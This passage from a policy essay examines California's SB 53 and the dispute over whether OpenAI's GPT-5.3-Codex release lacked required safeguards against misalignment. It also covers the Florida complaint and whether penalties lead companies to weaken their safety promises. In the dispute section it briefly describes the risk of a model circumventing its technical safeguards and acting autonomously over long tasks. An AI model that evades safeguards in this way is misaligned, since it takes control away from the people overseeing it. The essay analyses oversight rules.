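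SB 53 also fines the company, not the executive who made the decision. Individuals may be liable under other laws. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, names several OpenAI companies as defendants and also names Altman personally under the state's law against deceptive practices. No court has upheld the allegations. If the claim against him succeeded, executives would have a stronger reason to check what their companies say about safety.

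### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by leaving out safeguards that the framework requires for such a model. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

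The disagreement comes from two neighbouring cells of a table in the framework. One lists the safeguards for a model with High cyber capability, including "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", and contains no other condition. (A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend.) The other describes the risks, and in it OpenAI wrote that a model able to get round its technical safeguards could compromise the company's control of other risks "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. (Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.)

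OpenAI applies the condition in the risk cell to the safeguard too. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), released with the model, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy.

The safeguard concerns use of the model inside OpenAI, so if there was a breach, it happened when staff began to use the model on a large scale. That may have been before the public release that drew attention to it. OpenAI monitored all internal use of Codex through its standard tools, but the framework doesn't define "large-scale".

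The wording supports the critics' reading. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Encode sponsored the bill, so he has an interest in seeing it enforced, but anyone can check the wording in the cell. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary written before the dispute, describes cyber as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. This fits the critics' reading, though it concerns which category matters rather than autonomy.

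OpenAI's reading, that the cyber clause applies only to models with long-range autonomy, would also make the clause nearly redundant. The framework already lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response to long-range autonomy in a model with High capability in any tracked category.

OpenAI also has a reasonable argument. A reader would normally expect the safeguards in a row to address the risks in that row, and the misalignment risk there depends on autonomy. In an appendix, OpenAI also accepts "lack of autonomous capability" as one of the claims that can show it has addressed the danger of a misaligned model. So even on the critics' reading, the company might have met the requirement by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex could not act on its own for long enough.

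But it would have needed good evidence, and OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy. The company relied on substitutes, such as a test of tasks in a computer terminal, and on the judgment of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. Other evidence was mixed. The model solved none of the challenges in one of Irregular's tests of multi-stage attacks, but OpenAI thought its own cyber tests suggested improved autonomy over long tasks, and American government testers saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI also acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use, which reviews what a model has already done, would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards.

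The company treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out. It couldn't rule out long-range autonomy with a robust test either, but it treated the model as lacking that capability. If it had assumed the model had long-range autonomy too, it would have needed the extra safeguards on either reading of the table.

An ambiguous rule thus leaves discretion with the company that wrote it. To amend the framework, OpenAI would have needed a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group and a decision by its leadership. SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish any material change to the framework the law requires, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. OpenAI could reach the same result by interpreting the text instead and putting a note in a system card. It did at least publish the note, so outsiders could object.

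Whether any of this broke the law also depends on which document was OpenAI's legal framework in February, which is unclear from public accounts. The Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as binding. OpenAI now designates its Frontier Governance Framework as its legal framework, but it published that document only on 28 May. The act's ban on misleading statements exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which could protect OpenAI's claim that it complied, but the exemption does not cover a failure to follow the framework.

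The attorney general's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it does not appear to have announced a finding since. The allegation remains plausible but unproven.

When a contract is ambiguous, courts often read it against the party that drafted it. A safety framework could similarly require staff to follow the stricter reading of an ambiguous passage until the company amends the text. Under such a rule, OpenAI could still have argued that it never meant to require the safeguards, but it would have had to put them in place while it corrected the wording.

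### Whether penalties make companies promise less

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought the alleged breach was especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. In his summary, a company must adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice", may change it as needed, and must not violate it or lie about it. But a company that can choose its own plan and faces a penalty for breaking it can protect itself by choosing one that is easier to follow.

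A large fine for breaking a promise can deter a company from making it. Suppose a company is considering a promise not to release a model until certain safeguards are ready. The promise is worth $5 million to it in public trust, but there is a one in ten chance that keeping it would cost $60 million in delays. If the fine for a breach is $1 million, the company makes the promise and plans to break it if the delays occur, at an expected cost of $100,000. If the fine is $100 million, the company would have to keep the promise, at an expected cost of $6 million. It doesn't make the promise in that case, because the expected cost is more than the promise is worth.

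Under the higher fine, the company would not make the promise, but the public loses less than it might seem, because under the lower fine the company would have broken it in the one case where it mattered. The public still loses something, because employees can cite a clear promise in an argument, and outsiders can learn from a breach that the company's plans have changed. The example also leaves out promises that cost slightly less than they are worth, which a company would make and keep under the higher fine.

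OpenAI's documents provide some evidence of this incentive. The company now has a Frontier Governance Framework for legal purposes and a Preparedness Framework that includes practices beyond what the law requires, according to OpenAI (2026). The legal framework's provisions on cyber risk do not include the disputed clause on misalignment safeguards. They commit the company to tailoring its safeguards to the model "as appropriate". If the same dispute arose today, critics would find it harder to argue that breaking the clause broke SB 53.

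OpenAI may have separated the documents for good reasons. A company may be more willing to write down a new safeguard it wants to try if a failed experiment wouldn't break the law. The two documents also serve different purposes, since the legal one has to use definitions from Californian and European law. Anthropic loosened its policy within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, but Karnofsky gave other reasons for the change, so the timing is weak evidence that the law prompted it.

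Legislators can respond by setting minimum requirements for companies' rules, and OpenAI's legal framework suggests that this works to some extent. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but the legal framework had to use a threshold of about 50 deaths or $1 billion. OpenAI had also removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but the European code requires signatories to consider harmful manipulation. The legal framework therefore covers the subject again, though it commits OpenAI to little, since it describes the company's approach as "exploratory" and sets no risk tiers for manipulation.

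A legislature could go further and set the content of the promise, for example by requiring 14 days of testing before every major release. But a number that suits today's models could be wrong within a year, and legislatures amend laws slowly. Rules about procedure would probably last longer. SB 53 already requires companies to describe their internal governance. It could also require each framework to state who may grant exceptions, who interprets unclear wording, what default applies when test results are inconclusive, and which director receives reports about the chief executive. A company could still make a bad decision under such a framework, but the attorney general would know whom to ask about it.

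Stricter duties also cost money. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) argued that staff, monitoring technology and review committees would slow smaller developers and create a "moat" around companies like OpenAI. OpenAI argued in 2025 that small companies shouldn't carry burdens meant for large ones. The cost objection is strongest against duties such as continuous monitoring of a model's development, which may cost a start-up nearly as much as a large company. It is weaker against a duty to write down who decides. SB 53 also exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from publishing a framework.
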